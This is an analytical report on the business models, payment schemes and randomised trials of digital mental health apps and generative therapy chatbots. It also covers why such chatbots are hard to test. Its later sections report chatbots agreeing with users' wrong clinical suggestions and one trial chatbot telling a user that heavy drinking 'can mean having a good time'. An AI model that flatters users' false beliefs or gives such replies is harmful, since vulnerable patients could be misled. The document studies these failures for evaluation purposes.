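David Benshoof Klein, Click's chief executive, blames weak evidence. He argues in MedCity News that the first companies rushed basic products to market, expecting to collect proof later, and that insurers and doctors reasonably refused to make an exception for them. Klein has an interest in this argument because he presents his own company as the rigorous alternative.

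Still, Pear's evidence of savings was poor. One study examined insurance claims from 101 adults in the six months before and after they started reSET (Healthcare Dive, 2022). It had no control group, and people often enter addiction treatment after a crisis, so their hospital bills would probably have fallen anyway. In its results for 2021, Pear Therapeutics (2022) also claimed savings of $2,708 over nine months with reSET-O. That figure came from comparing 64 patients who used the app with patients who had not engaged with it, and the two groups may have differed in many other ways.

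Somryst is the main evidence against Klein's explanation. Tai and colleagues report that, despite its trial results, it had even less success with insurers than the addiction apps. Better evidence might have persuaded more insurers to pay for reSET, but Somryst shows that better evidence alone was not enough.

Others blame missing billing codes, the standard numbers that clinics and companies use to claim payment, but missing insurance coverage explains more. A code for prescription behavioural therapy apps took effect on 1 April 2022, and Pear's payment rate did not rise, going from 50% in the quarter before to 45% and 49% in the two quarters after. Six months is a short test, but a code only makes it possible to send a bill and doesn't oblige anyone to pay it. Medicare did not cover these products at the time, and private insurers often wait for Medicare's decision. Pear acknowledged in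 its third-quarter filing, quoted by MedCity News, that "only a limited number of insurers" had agreed to pay.

Pear also lost patients to prescribing friction, meaning the effort of seeing a doctor, getting an activation code and setting up the app. At least 40% of its prescriptions went unfilled in every quarter. But some of those patients may have stopped when they learned that their insurer wouldn't pay, which is a coverage problem. Doctors also wrote about 24% more prescriptions in the third quarter than in the first.

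Products sold without a prescription did not become profitable either. Akili tried selling directly to users, and DarioHealth sells apps and coaching through employers and health plans. DarioHealth's revenue in 2022 was $27.7 million, more than twice Pear's, but the company had a net loss of $63.8 million.

High costs are the hardest explanation to dismiss, because full payment for every prescription would have covered only a third of Pear's costs. But some of those costs resulted from the other problems. Pear needed a large sales operation because it had to persuade doctors to prescribe a new kind of treatment and each insurer to pay for it. Tai and colleagues call this a "trailblazer tax". A later company might not have to spend as much on this.

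Free substitutes probably mattered most where patients paid for themselves. Somryst cost them about $899, and a patient might reasonably ask why it cost so much more than other apps. But Pear went bankrupt about four months after the release of ChatGPT, so generative chatbots can't have contributed much to its failure. They more plausibly contributed to Woebot's failure, because Woebot offered conversation, which general assistants could soon provide more fluently. Darcy's published explanation focuses on the FDA, and without Woebot's accounts we can't tell how much the FDA and competition from chatbots each contributed.

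The figures suggest that Pear failed mainly because insurance coverage was limited and its costs were far too high for the number of patients it had. Weak evidence probably explains some of the insurers' reluctance.

### Medicare's codes and the ACCESS model

Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, began paying for some of these apps in January 2025. It created three billing codes for devices used as part of a behavioural health treatment plan, according to AAPC's *Get Up to Speed With These Medicare Digital Mental Health Treatment Codes*.

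| Code | What the clinic can bill for |
|---|---|
| G0552 | Supplying the app and helping the patient start |
| G0553 | The first 20 minutes a month that a clinician spends managing the treatment |
| G0554 | Each additional 20 minutes that month |

Clinics, not app makers, bill Medicare. A clinic obtains the app, provides it to a patient already in its care and claims the money back. When Medicare created the code G0552, it left the payment amount to the regional contractors that process its claims instead of setting a national price. A clinic might therefore pay $300 for an app without knowing whether it will get back $300, $100 or nothing, which is a good reason for a small practice not to offer one.

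The codes give companies a reason to seek authorisation, because Medicare pays only for apps that the FDA has cleared or granted De Novo. They first applied to the device type established for reSET. In 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) extended them to digital therapies for ADHD, the type established for EndeavorRx. If the FDA gave a generative chatbot a new device type, CMS would probably have to extend the codes again before clinics could use them for the chatbot.

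CMS has also asked for comments on paying separately for other digital tools that practitioners use in mental health treatment, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. If it paid for tools that the FDA has not authorised, chatbot makers would have less reason to run trials.

In December 2025, CMS announced ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), a voluntary ten-year programme that pays for results instead of devices or minutes. It is due to start in July 2026. Organisations that join receive regular payments for managing chronic conditions, including depression and anxiety, but earn the full amount only if enough of their patients reach set health targets. They can choose their technology, and a related pilot, TEMPO, lets selected makers supply devices that the FDA has not yet authorised.

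Paying for results can reward improvement that the treatment did not cause, so it may not solve the problem of weak evidence. For example, if a programme had paid for every patient whose PHQ-9 score fell by at least 5 points, a company could have earned a lot from Rejoyn's sham app, whose users' scores fell by slightly more than that on average.

An organisation could also meet its targets by choosing patients who are likely to recover, or by losing touch with those who aren't. A programme can limit this by adjusting the targets to how ill patients are at the start and by counting missing scores as failures.

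### Provisional listing in Germany

Germany has gone furthest in guaranteeing payment. Since 2020, its public health insurers have had to pay for any app in an official directory of digital health applications (DiGA). A doctor or psychotherapist can prescribe an app, or a patient with the relevant diagnosis can ask the insurer for it directly. The patient receives an activation code, and the maker can bill the insurer once the patient enters it.

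The federal medicines agency decides on each application within three months. If the maker of a lower-risk app has not yet proved a benefit, the agency can list the app provisionally for a year and extend the listing to two. Insurers pay for the app in the meantime. The maker sets its own price for the first twelve months, subject to some ceilings, and a negotiated price applies from the thirteenth month.

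GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the insurers' national association, reports how this worked out up to the end of 2025.

| DiGA listings, 2020–2025 | Apps |
|---|---|
| Listed in total | 74 |
| Permanent from the start, with proof of benefit | 14 |
| Provisional at first, later permanent | 34 |
| Still provisional | 10 |
| Removed | 16 |

Of the 50 provisional apps whose trial period had ended, 34 had a proven benefit and 16, about a third, did not. The makers of those 16 had expected to prove one, and insurers had already paid for patients to use the apps.

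Patients used these apps far more than they used Pear's. They activated 82% of the codes they received, compared with Pear's fulfilment rate of under 60%, and insurers paid for all the activated apps. Patients activated 695,000 codes in 2025, 63% more than the year before, at a cost of over €170 million. This suggests that coverage makes a large difference to use. But an obesity app, Oviva Direkt, accounted for 44% of those activations, and GKV-Spitzenverband attributes much of the growth to heavy marketing and to services that arrange a quick video appointment for a certificate.

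Prices fell sharply once insurers could negotiate. For the 40 apps with a negotiated price, the average dropped 59%, from €552 to €227, for a course that usually lasted 90 days. The depression program deprexis went from €297.50 in the first year to €228, and HelloBetter's panic program went from €599 to €230.

Proving an app's benefit early seems to have done little to raise its negotiated price. Apps with a permanent listing from the start had an average negotiated price of €227.66, compared with €227.28 for those that proved their benefit later. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups treat different conditions. But a company that expects about €227 either way has a reason to start selling before it finishes its trial.

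Suppose a maker charges €544, the average initial price, and 1,000 patients activate its app in each of two provisional years. It can keep the first year's €544,000 whatever happens. If it proves a benefit and agrees a price of €227, it must repay insurers the difference for the second year, €317,000. If it fails to prove a benefit, it will usually have to repay the second year's full €544,000. A company that has already spent the money may be unable to repay it.

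This has happened with sinCephalea, a €690 app for preventing migraine. The agency delisted it after two years because it did not accept the evidence of benefit, but a court ordered a provisional relisting while the maker challenged the decision. The maker entered insolvency proceedings in February 2025, and insurers may lose more than €10 million. By the end of 2025, nine DiGA makers had declared themselves insolvent, even though they had the guaranteed coverage that Pear had lacked.

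GKV-Spitzenverband, which represents the organisations that pay, wants to abolish provisional listing and apply negotiated prices from the first day. BVMed, an industry association, calls GKV-Spitzenverband's conclusions one-sided and suggests that unclear or very demanding evidence requirements may also be part of the problem. Independent researchers have been critical too. *Hohe Preise trotz mangelhaft nachgewiesener Wirksamkeit* (2025), from Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg, reports high prices despite poorly demonstrated effectiveness.

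Since January 2026, German law has required price agreements to link part of the payment to results. Under a draft regulation, makers would regularly report how long and how often patients use an app, how satisfied they are and how they rate their own health. The first reports would not be due until April 2027. Insurers and makers, who disagree on most other points, both describe the scheme as bureaucracy from which they would learn nothing new. Their objection has some merit because the reports would have no control group, but usage data would at least show which apps patients activate and then abandon.

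The makers also oppose a proposal for automatic discounts on apps with high sales. Their association, Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung, argues that this would make volume matter more than proven benefit. *Kritische DiGA-E-Rezept-Pilotierung* (2026), the association's letter seeking help from members of parliament, reports that patients in a pilot redeemed only 15 of 119 electronic prescriptions fully digitally, compared with 50% to 70% for paper ones. The paper figure comes from the industry's own samples, but the pilot shows that patients can have trouble redeeming a prescription even when somebody else is paying.

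### Incentives for a chatbot maker

A company with a generative chatbot could seek income from any of these schemes or sell subscriptions to a wellness product, and each option rewards something different.

| Source of income | What earns the money | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Wellness subscription | The user keeps paying | Avoiding treatment claims and keeping people subscribed |
| Medicare codes | A clinic supplies an authorised app | Seeking authorisation and winning over clinics |
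| ACCESS | Patients reach health targets | Improving scores, or enrolling people likely to improve |
| DiGA | The patient activates a code | Getting listed early and promoting the app widely |

For most makers in the US, the wellness route still looks like the safer business. Suppose authorisation, including the trials, costs $10 million and the company makes $200 on each paid course. It would need 50,000 paid courses to recover the cost. If only 28 of every 100 prescriptions earned money, as with Pear, doctors would have to write about 180,000. In summer 2022, Pear lowered its forecast for the year to at most 45,000. The maker of a wellness chatbot avoids the cost of authorisation, but has to persuade people to pay for something that a general assistant may offer free.

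The first company to win authorisation for a chatbot would also help its competitors. They could cite that chatbot as a predicate and approach insurers that had already decided whether to pay for one. A company may therefore prefer to sell a wellness product until another company has won authorisation.

Germany offers a stronger reason to seek official recognition early, since an app can be listed provisionally and earn money while its trial is still running. It also exempts apps whose main function relies on AI from the price ceilings, which for mental illness stood at €599.40 per 90 days in mid-2026. However, makers of apps in a higher risk class, IIb, have to prove a benefit before listing, so the maker of a chatbot in that class would have to pay for its trial without income from German insurers.

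Payment can also affect how a company designs the conversations. Each reply from a language model costs money to generate, so a company that receives a fixed sum per course of treatment earns more from a patient who uses the chatbot less. This could lead the company to discourage dependence, but also to cut useful conversations short. A subscription creates nearly the opposite incentive, because the company loses income when a patient recovers and cancels.

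## Randomised trials of generative chatbots

In the randomised trials so far, people who use a generative chatbot for a few weeks usually report less depression than people who get nothing. The advantage tends to shrink or disappear when the comparison group also has something to use, as it did when McFadyen and colleagues compared a chatbot with a CBT workbook. Most of the trials are short, and in nearly all of them participants knew which treatment they had and rated their own symptoms.

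### Therabot

Researchers at Dartmouth College developed Therabot, a text chatbot, and ran the best-known trial of it. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They screened people for clinically significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 people to four weeks with Therabot and 104 to a waitlist, according to The Mental Elf, a blog that appraises mental health research. They measured symptoms after four and eight weeks.

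The table uses figures from the review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*.

| Symptoms | Average fall with Therabot | Effect size compared with the waitlist |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 51% | about 0.85 |
| Anxiety | 31% | about 0.84 |
| Eating and weight concerns | 19% | about 0.82 |

The percentages describe only the change among Therabot users. The effect sizes compare that change with the waitlist's and are large. By the bell-curve estimate used earlier for Rejoyn, a Therabot user would have improved more than a person on the waitlist about 73 times in 100, compared with 55 for Rejoyn and its sham. But Rejoyn's comparison group also had an app and a reason to expect it to help, while people on Therabot's waitlist knew they were waiting for treatment, so we can't tell from these two trials which product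 works better.

Therabot users exchanged an average of 260 messages and spent 6.2 hours with the chatbot, far more than the hour or so that people spent on Limbic's app in McFadyen's trial. Daily prompts probably increased use. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), researcher Nicholas Jacobson says the team did not expect people to "almost treat the software like a friend". Users also rated their bond with Therabot fairly highly. A bond may keep people talking, but the trial had no second chatbot for comparison, so it could not show that the bond reduced symptoms.

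Heinz and colleagues report that staff monitored the conversations and intervened 28 times, 15 times for safety concerns and 13 times to correct something Therabot had written. At 260 messages for each of 106 people, that is roughly one intervention per 1,000 messages, or about one for every four users. The interventions are unlikely to explain much of the average benefit, since most users never needed one. They matter more for safety, because with a chatbot, as Michael Heinz says in Dartmouth's statement, "patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back". Without monitoring, someone might have come to harm, and a company that sold the same chatbot without staff could not claim the trial's safety record.

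In the MindSite News letter *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, a psychologist who chairs the Psychotherapy Action Network, a group that promotes psychotherapy, criticised the trial's design and objected that the chatbot's developer had conducted it. The objection to developer-run trials applies to much of this field, including the trials of Rejoyn and Motivista. Random assignment stops developers from putting the most promising patients in the treatment group, but it doesn't stop an enthusiastic team from raising participants' hopes. Because the control group was a waitlist and participants rated their own symptoms, any improvement they reported because of raised hopes would count as a benefit of the chatbot. The weak control therefore makes the conflict of interest more serious.

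### Two versions of Woebot

The trial by Campellone and colleagues, by contrast, had a much better control than a waitlist but did not measure symptoms.

In October 2023, the researchers, who all worked for Woebot Health, randomly assigned 81 adults to a generative version of Woebot and 79 to the rule-based version. For two weeks, both versions offered the same two tools, one for challenging negative thoughts and one for recording things to be grateful for. Participants didn't need to have depression or anxiety. The researchers excluded anyone who had a plan or intent to end their life, or who had attempted suicide in the past year.

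The researchers did not tell participants which version they had. At the end, 66% of the generative group and 34% of the rule-based group identified their version correctly. If participants could choose only between the two versions, the 66% of the rule-based group who were wrong thought they had the generative version, the same proportion as in the generative group. Participants' guesses were therefore unrelated to the version they had. Among the trials in this section, this is the clearest evidence that researchers can blind people to the kind of chatbot they are using.

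The blinding probably worked partly because the generative version was tightly constrained. Software checked each message before passing it to the language model and withheld any that suggested a risk of self-harm or violence. It then checked the model's reply against a set of rules and a list of banned words. A chatbot this restricted sounds much like a scripted one, and participants would more easily recognise one with fewer restrictions.

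People used the generative version of Woebot on more days but had more sessions and exchanges with the rule-based one. The clearest difference was in how often users agreed with the chatbot's summary of their problem, which was 98% of the time for the generative version and 69% for the rule-based one. Even so, satisfaction and the users' bond with Woebot were similar in the two groups, at least within two weeks. The trial was not large enough to test for differences, so the team presented only descriptive figures.

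After the trial, two members of the team reviewed each of the model's 2,207 replies. None gave a diagnosis or medical advice or broke the team's other rules. Four were undesirable in other ways. Three answered a Spanish speaker in Spanish, and one told a user with a hangover that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories", which would be a bad reply to somebody with a drinking problem.

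Woebot's trial was also dated by the time the paper came out in 2025, because most of the generative features ran on text-davinci-003, a model that OpenAI had already withdrawn.

### ChatGPT as the comparison

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared ChatMind, their generative chatbot for solution-focused therapy, with a general assistant. In this brief form of therapy, the patient describes a goal and looks for small steps towards it.

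The researchers enrolled 185 adults and analysed 147. The ChatMind group (44 people) had three sessions a week for three weeks. The ChatGPT group (60 people) talked to ChatGPT three times a week for at least ten minutes about whatever was bothering them. The remaining 43 only filled in questionnaires.

| Outcome | ChatMind compared with questionnaires only | ChatGPT compared with questionnaires only |
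|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 0.47 (p = 0.01) | 0.44 (p = 0.02) |
| Depression and its effect on daily life (ODSIS) | 0.25 (p = 0.22) | 0.12 (p = 0.53) |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 0.37 (p = 0.11) | 0.27 (p = 0.22) |
| Well-being (WHO-5) | 0.12 (p = 0.53) | 0.20 (p = 0.29) |

The figures are effect sizes, and all favour the chatbots. In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, the specialist design seems to have added very little benefit over ChatGPT. The two chatbots differed by 0.19 points on the 27-point PHQ-9 (p = 0.87), and neither was significantly better on any other outcome. If Kuta and colleagues had left out the ChatGPT group, they could have reported that a specialist chatbot significantly reduced depression.

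ChatGPT is a demanding control because, like ChatMind, it gives people attentive replies at any hour and a reason to expect some help, and it can suggest many of the same exercises. The comparison therefore tests whether the specialist chatbot's therapeutic design adds any benefit beyond these shared features. ChatGPT is also a realistic control, because people who decide against buying ChatMind will often use a free assistant instead of doing nothing.

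The trial made using ChatGPT somewhat more like therapy than it usually is. Participants had a schedule, received reminders twice a week and were told to talk to it as if it were a therapy chatbot. In ordinary life, someone might ask ChatGPT for recipes all week and mention their low mood once. A specialist app that gets people to regularly set aside time for their problems could have an advantage that this trial removed.

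The trial was also too small to show that the two chatbots are equally good. The researchers planned for a very large effect, 1.24, taken from a trial of human therapists. With groups of 44 and 60, the rule of thumb used earlier gives a smallest detectable difference of about 0.56. The trial would probably have missed a modest difference between ChatMind and ChatGPT in either direction.

The questionnaire-only group was in effect a waitlist, because all participants got access to ChatMind afterwards. That access was the only reward, so the trial would have attracted people who wanted to try the product. The researchers recruited partly through VOS, a wellbeing app from ChatMind's parent company. They also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, which makes the results hard to apply to patients. In the ChatMind group, 39% completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group,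 although the ChatMind figure came from the app and the ChatGPT figure from participants' own reports.

The paper's abstract places random assignment before the first questionnaire, but its methods section places it afterwards. If the abstract is right, 38 people left between assignment and the first measurement, and the remaining groups may not have been comparable. The safeguards described in the paper did not include staff reading the conversations to catch dangerous replies. ChatMind had software that detected talk of suicide and directed users to a helpline, while the researchers relied on OpenAI's safeguards for the ChatGPT group.

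*GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a small pilot, found a different pattern of engagement. It assigned 45 university students to a chatbot for dialectical behaviour therapy (a treatment that teaches people to manage strong emotions), a general chatbot or a static web page. Adherence was highest with the specialist chatbot, at 71.4% of participant-weeks, and lowest with the general chatbot, at 42.3%. Students' messages also became more positive with the specialist chatbot. But more positive wording during a mindfulness exercise may not mean less distress the next day, and Ye and colleagues state that they have not established clinical efficacy.

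Researchers can also compare the same foundation model under different instructions. Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression*, assigned 60 Afghan women to ordinary GPT-4, GPT-4 instructed to listen empathetically, or a waitlist. The empathetic version is similar to the sympathetic listener needed as a control in a trial of a CBT chatbot. Its conversations had a more positive tone than those with ordinary GPT-4, and the women's writing style matched the chatbot's more closely. Women with a closer match also had larger falls in anxiety and depression. This is only a correlation in a very small trial, and women who were already feeling better may have found it easier to match the chatbot's style.

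A result against a general assistant also becomes dated as those assistants change. According to the same review that reports Therabot's effect sizes, the specialist chatbot XiaoE was more effective against depression than a generic chatbot in an earlier trial with 148 Chinese students, but general chatbots were far less capable then. Even within Kuta's trial, the ChatGPT model varied, because users who reached the free message limit were switched automatically from GPT-4o to a smaller model.

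### Longer trials and human therapists

Few researchers have followed users for more than three months. The longest of these randomised trials found no benefit, but it tested a chatbot for maternal health, which was not designed mainly to treat depression or anxiety. Its 400 participants were women from racial or ethnic minorities in the US who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old (Yesil, 2026, *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*). Half got the chatbot, and half got a children's book every month.

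After a year, the chatbot group scored 0.23 points lower on the PHQ-9 and 0.10 points higher on the GAD-7. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Gallagher (2026) reports in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* that the proportion of people with moderate to severe symptoms did not differ either.

This null result is more informative than Kuta's because the trial was large enough to estimate the effect fairly precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the PHQ-9 runs from a benefit of 1.05 points to a harm of 0.59. Even a 1.05-point benefit would be smaller than Rejoyn's 1.58-point advantage over its sham on the same scale. But the researchers did not select participants for depression, and those with few symptoms at the start had little room to improve. The trial is good evidence against giving new mothers an information chatbot to prevent depression,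 but much weaker evidence about a therapy chatbot for mothers who already have it.

Greater use of the maternal chatbot was associated with longer sleep but also with more anxiety. Anxious mothers may have asked more questions, or the chatbot's answers may have made them more anxious. The trial cannot separate these explanations.

A trial in university students with psychological distress had a more encouraging result and a harder comparison. Researchers assigned the students to twelve weeks of a conversational AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waitlist, and followed them up three months after treatment ended. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that anxiety at twelve weeks was lower with the AI than with group therapy. None of the six pivotal trials of prescription apps compared the app with a rival treatment in this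 way.

Group therapy is not the best that a human therapist can offer, though, and shy or anxious students may find it particularly hard. Students who felt a stronger bond with the AI used it more and seemed to improve more as a result, but this was only a correlation. The researchers suggest in Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* that the AI is best suited to early intervention or to supplementing other care.

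In *The Digital Mirror*, Cavalera, Frisone and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot with individual therapy in 104 women living in conflict zones. Both groups became less anxious, but the women who saw psychologists improved more. Those women had three one-hour sessions a week, about three times what most therapy patients get, so the trial doesn't show how the chatbot would compare with weekly therapy. Unlike most participants in this section, the women in both groups had anxiety disorders, not just raised scores. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how much their anxiety would have fallen anyway.

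Slingshot AI has followed users for up to a year without a control group. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the company's chatbot to 299 US adults with at least moderate symptoms. By ten weeks, depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79. These figures look like Therabot's effect sizes but aren't comparable, because they measure change from the users' own starting point. On that measure, Rejoyn's sham group, who memorised shapes, improved by nearly 1.3 standard deviations, although the scales and the patients were different. Hull and colleagues also grouped users by how their symptoms changed over time, and 57.2% were in the group that did not respond.

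### Pooled results

Because the individual trials are small, researchers have combined them in meta-analyses, which average the results and give more weight to the more precise trials. Several of these meta-analyses cover "AI chatbots" in general, and much of their evidence comes from chatbots that can't compose their own replies.

Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) combined ten trials of CBT chatbots in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, published in November. For depression, the effect size was −0.40 across all ten trials (1,301 participants), where a negative value means fewer symptoms with the chatbot. For anxiety, it was −0.03 across eight trials (1,161 participants), which is practically no effect.

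Only two of the ten chatbots were generative. The other eight selected from prepared replies. The two generative trials had 331 participants in total. One compared XiaoE with an e-book for a week, and the other compared a different chatbot with a waitlist for three weeks. Both chatbots used older technology than today's assistants. Therabot is not among the ten, and Yuan and colleagues added no trials when they updated their search in August 2026. The headline figure of −0.40 is therefore mostly evidence about rule-based chatbots.

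The researchers compared the two kinds and found an effect size of −0.27 for generative chatbots and −0.25 for the others, with no significant difference. Both are smaller than the overall −0.40, which is odd because an average should lie between its parts. The subgroup analysis probably gave large trials more weight than the main analysis did. If so, the benefit is smaller in the larger trials. Consistent with this, the largest of the ten trials, with 487 people in Malawi, had an effect of only −0.07, and a statistical test in the paper found signs of exaggerated effects in small trials.

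Chatbots did better against books (−0.53) than against waitlists (−0.19), although a book ought to be the harder comparison. Four of the five trials with books were in students or other young people, while the Malawi trial supplied most of the waitlist participants. The effect of the control therefore can't be separated from differences between the people, the chatbots and the countries.

Yuan and colleagues rate the certainty of their evidence as low. Their prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a similar new trial would probably fall, runs from −1.09 to 0.30. A company that ran another trial could therefore find a very large benefit, no benefit or some harm.

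The anxiety result is more precise, and its confidence interval excludes anything but a very small benefit. The benefit may be small because only one of the ten chatbots used exposure, in which patients gradually face what they fear. Exposure is central to treating many anxiety disorders, and a chatbot that cannot detect a patient's rising panic may pace the exposure poorly. Another possible reason is that many participants had only mild anxiety. Therabot had a much larger effect, but its trial enrolled people with more serious symptoms and compared it with a waitlist.

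A second meta-analysis, in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, is more relevant here because it covers only generative AI. Yesil (2026) summarises its 20 randomised trials in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*. The effect size was −0.21 for depression and −0.14 for anxiety. Only the depression result was statistically significant, and it was barely so. It was no longer significant when the researchers used a more cautious method. They rated 14 of the trials at high risk of bias and only two at low risk.

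The average effect of 0.21 is about what Rejoyn achieved against its sham, but some of the 20 trials used easier comparisons, so the similarity doesn't show that generative chatbots work as well as Rejoyn. The average also combines chatbots as different as a therapy program and an information service, so a good product could do much better. Yesil fairly concludes that generation is "an unproven active ingredient", but he goes too far in suggesting that simpler chatbots achieve equivalent results, because finding no difference in small trials doesn't establish that there is none.

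A third review, *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, combined eleven trials with 2,220 people and found a pooled effect of −0.46. Its confidence interval, −1.02 to 0.10, includes zero, but the paper also reports a p-value of 0.01. The interval and the p-value can't both come from the same calculation. The interval is the safer guide because it comes from a cautious method suited to a small number of very different trials.

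Readers also have to check how a review labels its chatbots. Cavalera and colleagues call Woebot, Wysa and Tess "GenAI therapy systems", although the Woebot trials in Yuan's meta-analysis tested versions that selected prepared replies. The review also presents Therabot's results alongside those of *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025). That trial tested a rule-based, single-session chatbot for people waiting for eating disorder treatment, so its results can't support a claim about software that writes its own replies.

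### Chatbots and prescription apps compared

The table sets four of the chatbot trials beside the main trials of Rejoyn and Somryst.

| Trial | Condition at entry | Control | Who rated symptoms | Main endpoint set in advance | Length | Fixed content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejoyn | Major depressive disorder | Sham app | Interviewers unaware of the group | Yes, narrowly missed | 6 weeks | Yes |
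| Somryst | Insomnia for at least 6 months | Online education | Participants | Yes | 9 weeks, followed for a year | Yes |
| Therabot | Symptoms above a screening threshold | Waitlist | Participants | Yes | 4 weeks, followed to week 8 | No, and staff corrected some replies |
| Woebot | None required | Rule-based version | Nobody | No symptom endpoint | 2 weeks | Partly, with fixed tools and generated replies |
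| ChatMind | None required, psychiatric patients excluded | ChatGPT, or questionnaires only | Participants | Yes, four outcomes | 3 weeks | No, and ChatGPT switched models |
| Maternal chatbot | None required | Monthly children's books | Participants | Yes | 12 months | No |

Therabot's evidence comes closest to that of the prescription apps, and the gap between it and Somryst's is narrower than Therabot's critics suggest. Somryst's users also rated their own symptoms and could probably tell that they had the better option, and the FDA accepted that. An education control and a longer follow-up would have made the case for Therabot considerably stronger, and neither requires a new method.

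The gap with Rejoyn is wider. None of the four chatbot trials used interviewers who didn't know which group each participant was in, and none had a control that was both convincing and free of therapy. Woebot's trial had a convincing control, but the control contained the same CBT tools, and the trial had no symptom score, so it could not show whether either version helped. A researcher could fairly easily combine the blinding from Woebot's trial with the patients and outcomes from Therabot's. That trial would show whether replies composed for the individual work better than scripted ones, which no trial in the table can show.

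Short trials are a particular problem for depression, which often lifts and returns. A chatbot could speed up a recovery that would have happened anyway, leaving its users ahead of the control group at four weeks but level with it at six months. A faster recovery may still be worth having, but a clinic would want to know whether the chatbot makes recovery quicker or more lasting.

Apart from the lack of fixed content, the chatbot trials' weaknesses are mostly a matter of size and money. Suppose a therapy chatbot truly outperforms a credible control by 0.2 standard deviations, close to the pooled estimate. The rule of thumb gives 400 people per group. If 28% drop out, as in the average app trial, researchers need to recruit about 560 per group, or 1,120 in total. That is more than five times as many as in Therabot's trial, but slightly fewer than the 1,149 in the larger trial behind Somryst.

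## Testing a device whose conversations are not fixed

A trial of a scripted app tests a finite set of content. If one of Rejoyn's lessons contained a harmful sentence, a reviewer could find it by reading the lessons, and many of the 194 people assigned to the app in its trial would have seen it.

A rule-based chatbot complicates this only a little. Suppose it selects one of three prepared replies at each of ten points. Patients could take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes through the conversation, far more than a trial could cover, but a reviewer would have only 30 replies to read.

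A generative chatbot has no complete list of replies. Therabot's 106 users exchanged about 27,600 messages with it during the trial, and the next user's conversation would have been different from all of theirs. The trial therefore tested only a sample of what Therabot can write. That sample is enough to estimate the average benefit for similar people using the same chatbot, but it provides much less assurance about any particular reply. The estimate may also stop applying if the chatbot changes.

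### Why conversations vary

Patients can type anything, and one message might mention a new medicine, a violent partner and a line from a song. Testers can try many kinds of message, but only the kinds they think of. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA acknowledges the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test.

The same message can also get different replies, so a chatbot that handles it well once may handle it badly on a later attempt. This happens because a language model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely options. Developers can reduce the randomness, but a slight change in the patient's wording may still change the reply. In 2024, the FDA's outside advisers suggested that makers report how repeatable their results are, which requires sending the same messages many times.

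Each reply affects what the patient says next. Suppose a man writes that he has argued with his daughter. One version of a chatbot asks what she said, and he describes the argument. Another suggests a breathing exercise, and he says he isn't in the mood. By the tenth message, he may have told the first version, but not the second, about his drinking.

Quality also tends to fall as conversations get longer. *MindEval* (2025), a test of mental health support in which language models play the patients and score the replies, found that the models it tested performed considerably worse in 40-turn conversations than in 20-turn ones. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested five models on questions that real patients had asked doctors. The share of wrong answers roughly tripled between a patient's first question and second follow-up.

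Testing one reply at a time can miss this. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), two DeepSeek models made the right diagnosis about 64% of the time when they received all the patient's information at once. When they had to obtain it through conversation, one fell to 29.4% and the other to 18.0%. But three OpenAI models did better in conversation, so single-reply scores didn't predict whether a model would improve or get worse. These were general medical cases, and a therapy chatbot might behave differently.

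Chatbots also tend to agree with users. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, gave 17 models clinical questions and suggested possible answers one at a time. Models that had at first declined to answer then accepted wrong suggestions about as often as right ones, up to half the time. If a patient says "everyone at work hates me", a CBT therapist would usually ask what the evidence is, while a chatbot that agrees may strengthen the belief. A scripted lesson stays the same whatever the patient believes.

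Finally, the supplier can withdraw or replace the foundation model, as OpenAI did with the one behind most of Woebot's generative features. Lenz points out that performance may also drift without a discrete change to the product. For example, new users may bring different problems or describe them differently.

### Why recordings cannot be replayed

Developers of software that reads X-rays can test every update on the same set of images with known answers. Running recorded conversations through a chatbot's new model doesn't work as an equivalent test.

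In the example above, the man's second message answers the old model's question about his daughter. If the new model asks how he has been sleeping, his recorded reply will still be, "She said I never listen." The rest of the conversation no longer makes sense, so any score for it would be meaningless.

In *Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical Device*, Giese (2026) notes that the same problem rules out running a new model silently beside a live one, because the patient never responds to the silent model. Giese is a partner at Innolitics, which advises device makers. He expects that a major update may require new conversations with real people, which would make testing more expensive.

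Developers can still give a new model the first ten messages of a recorded conversation and judge the reply it writes next. This is a useful test of one reply. But the old model's replies shaped those ten messages, and a conversation with the new model might never have reached that point.

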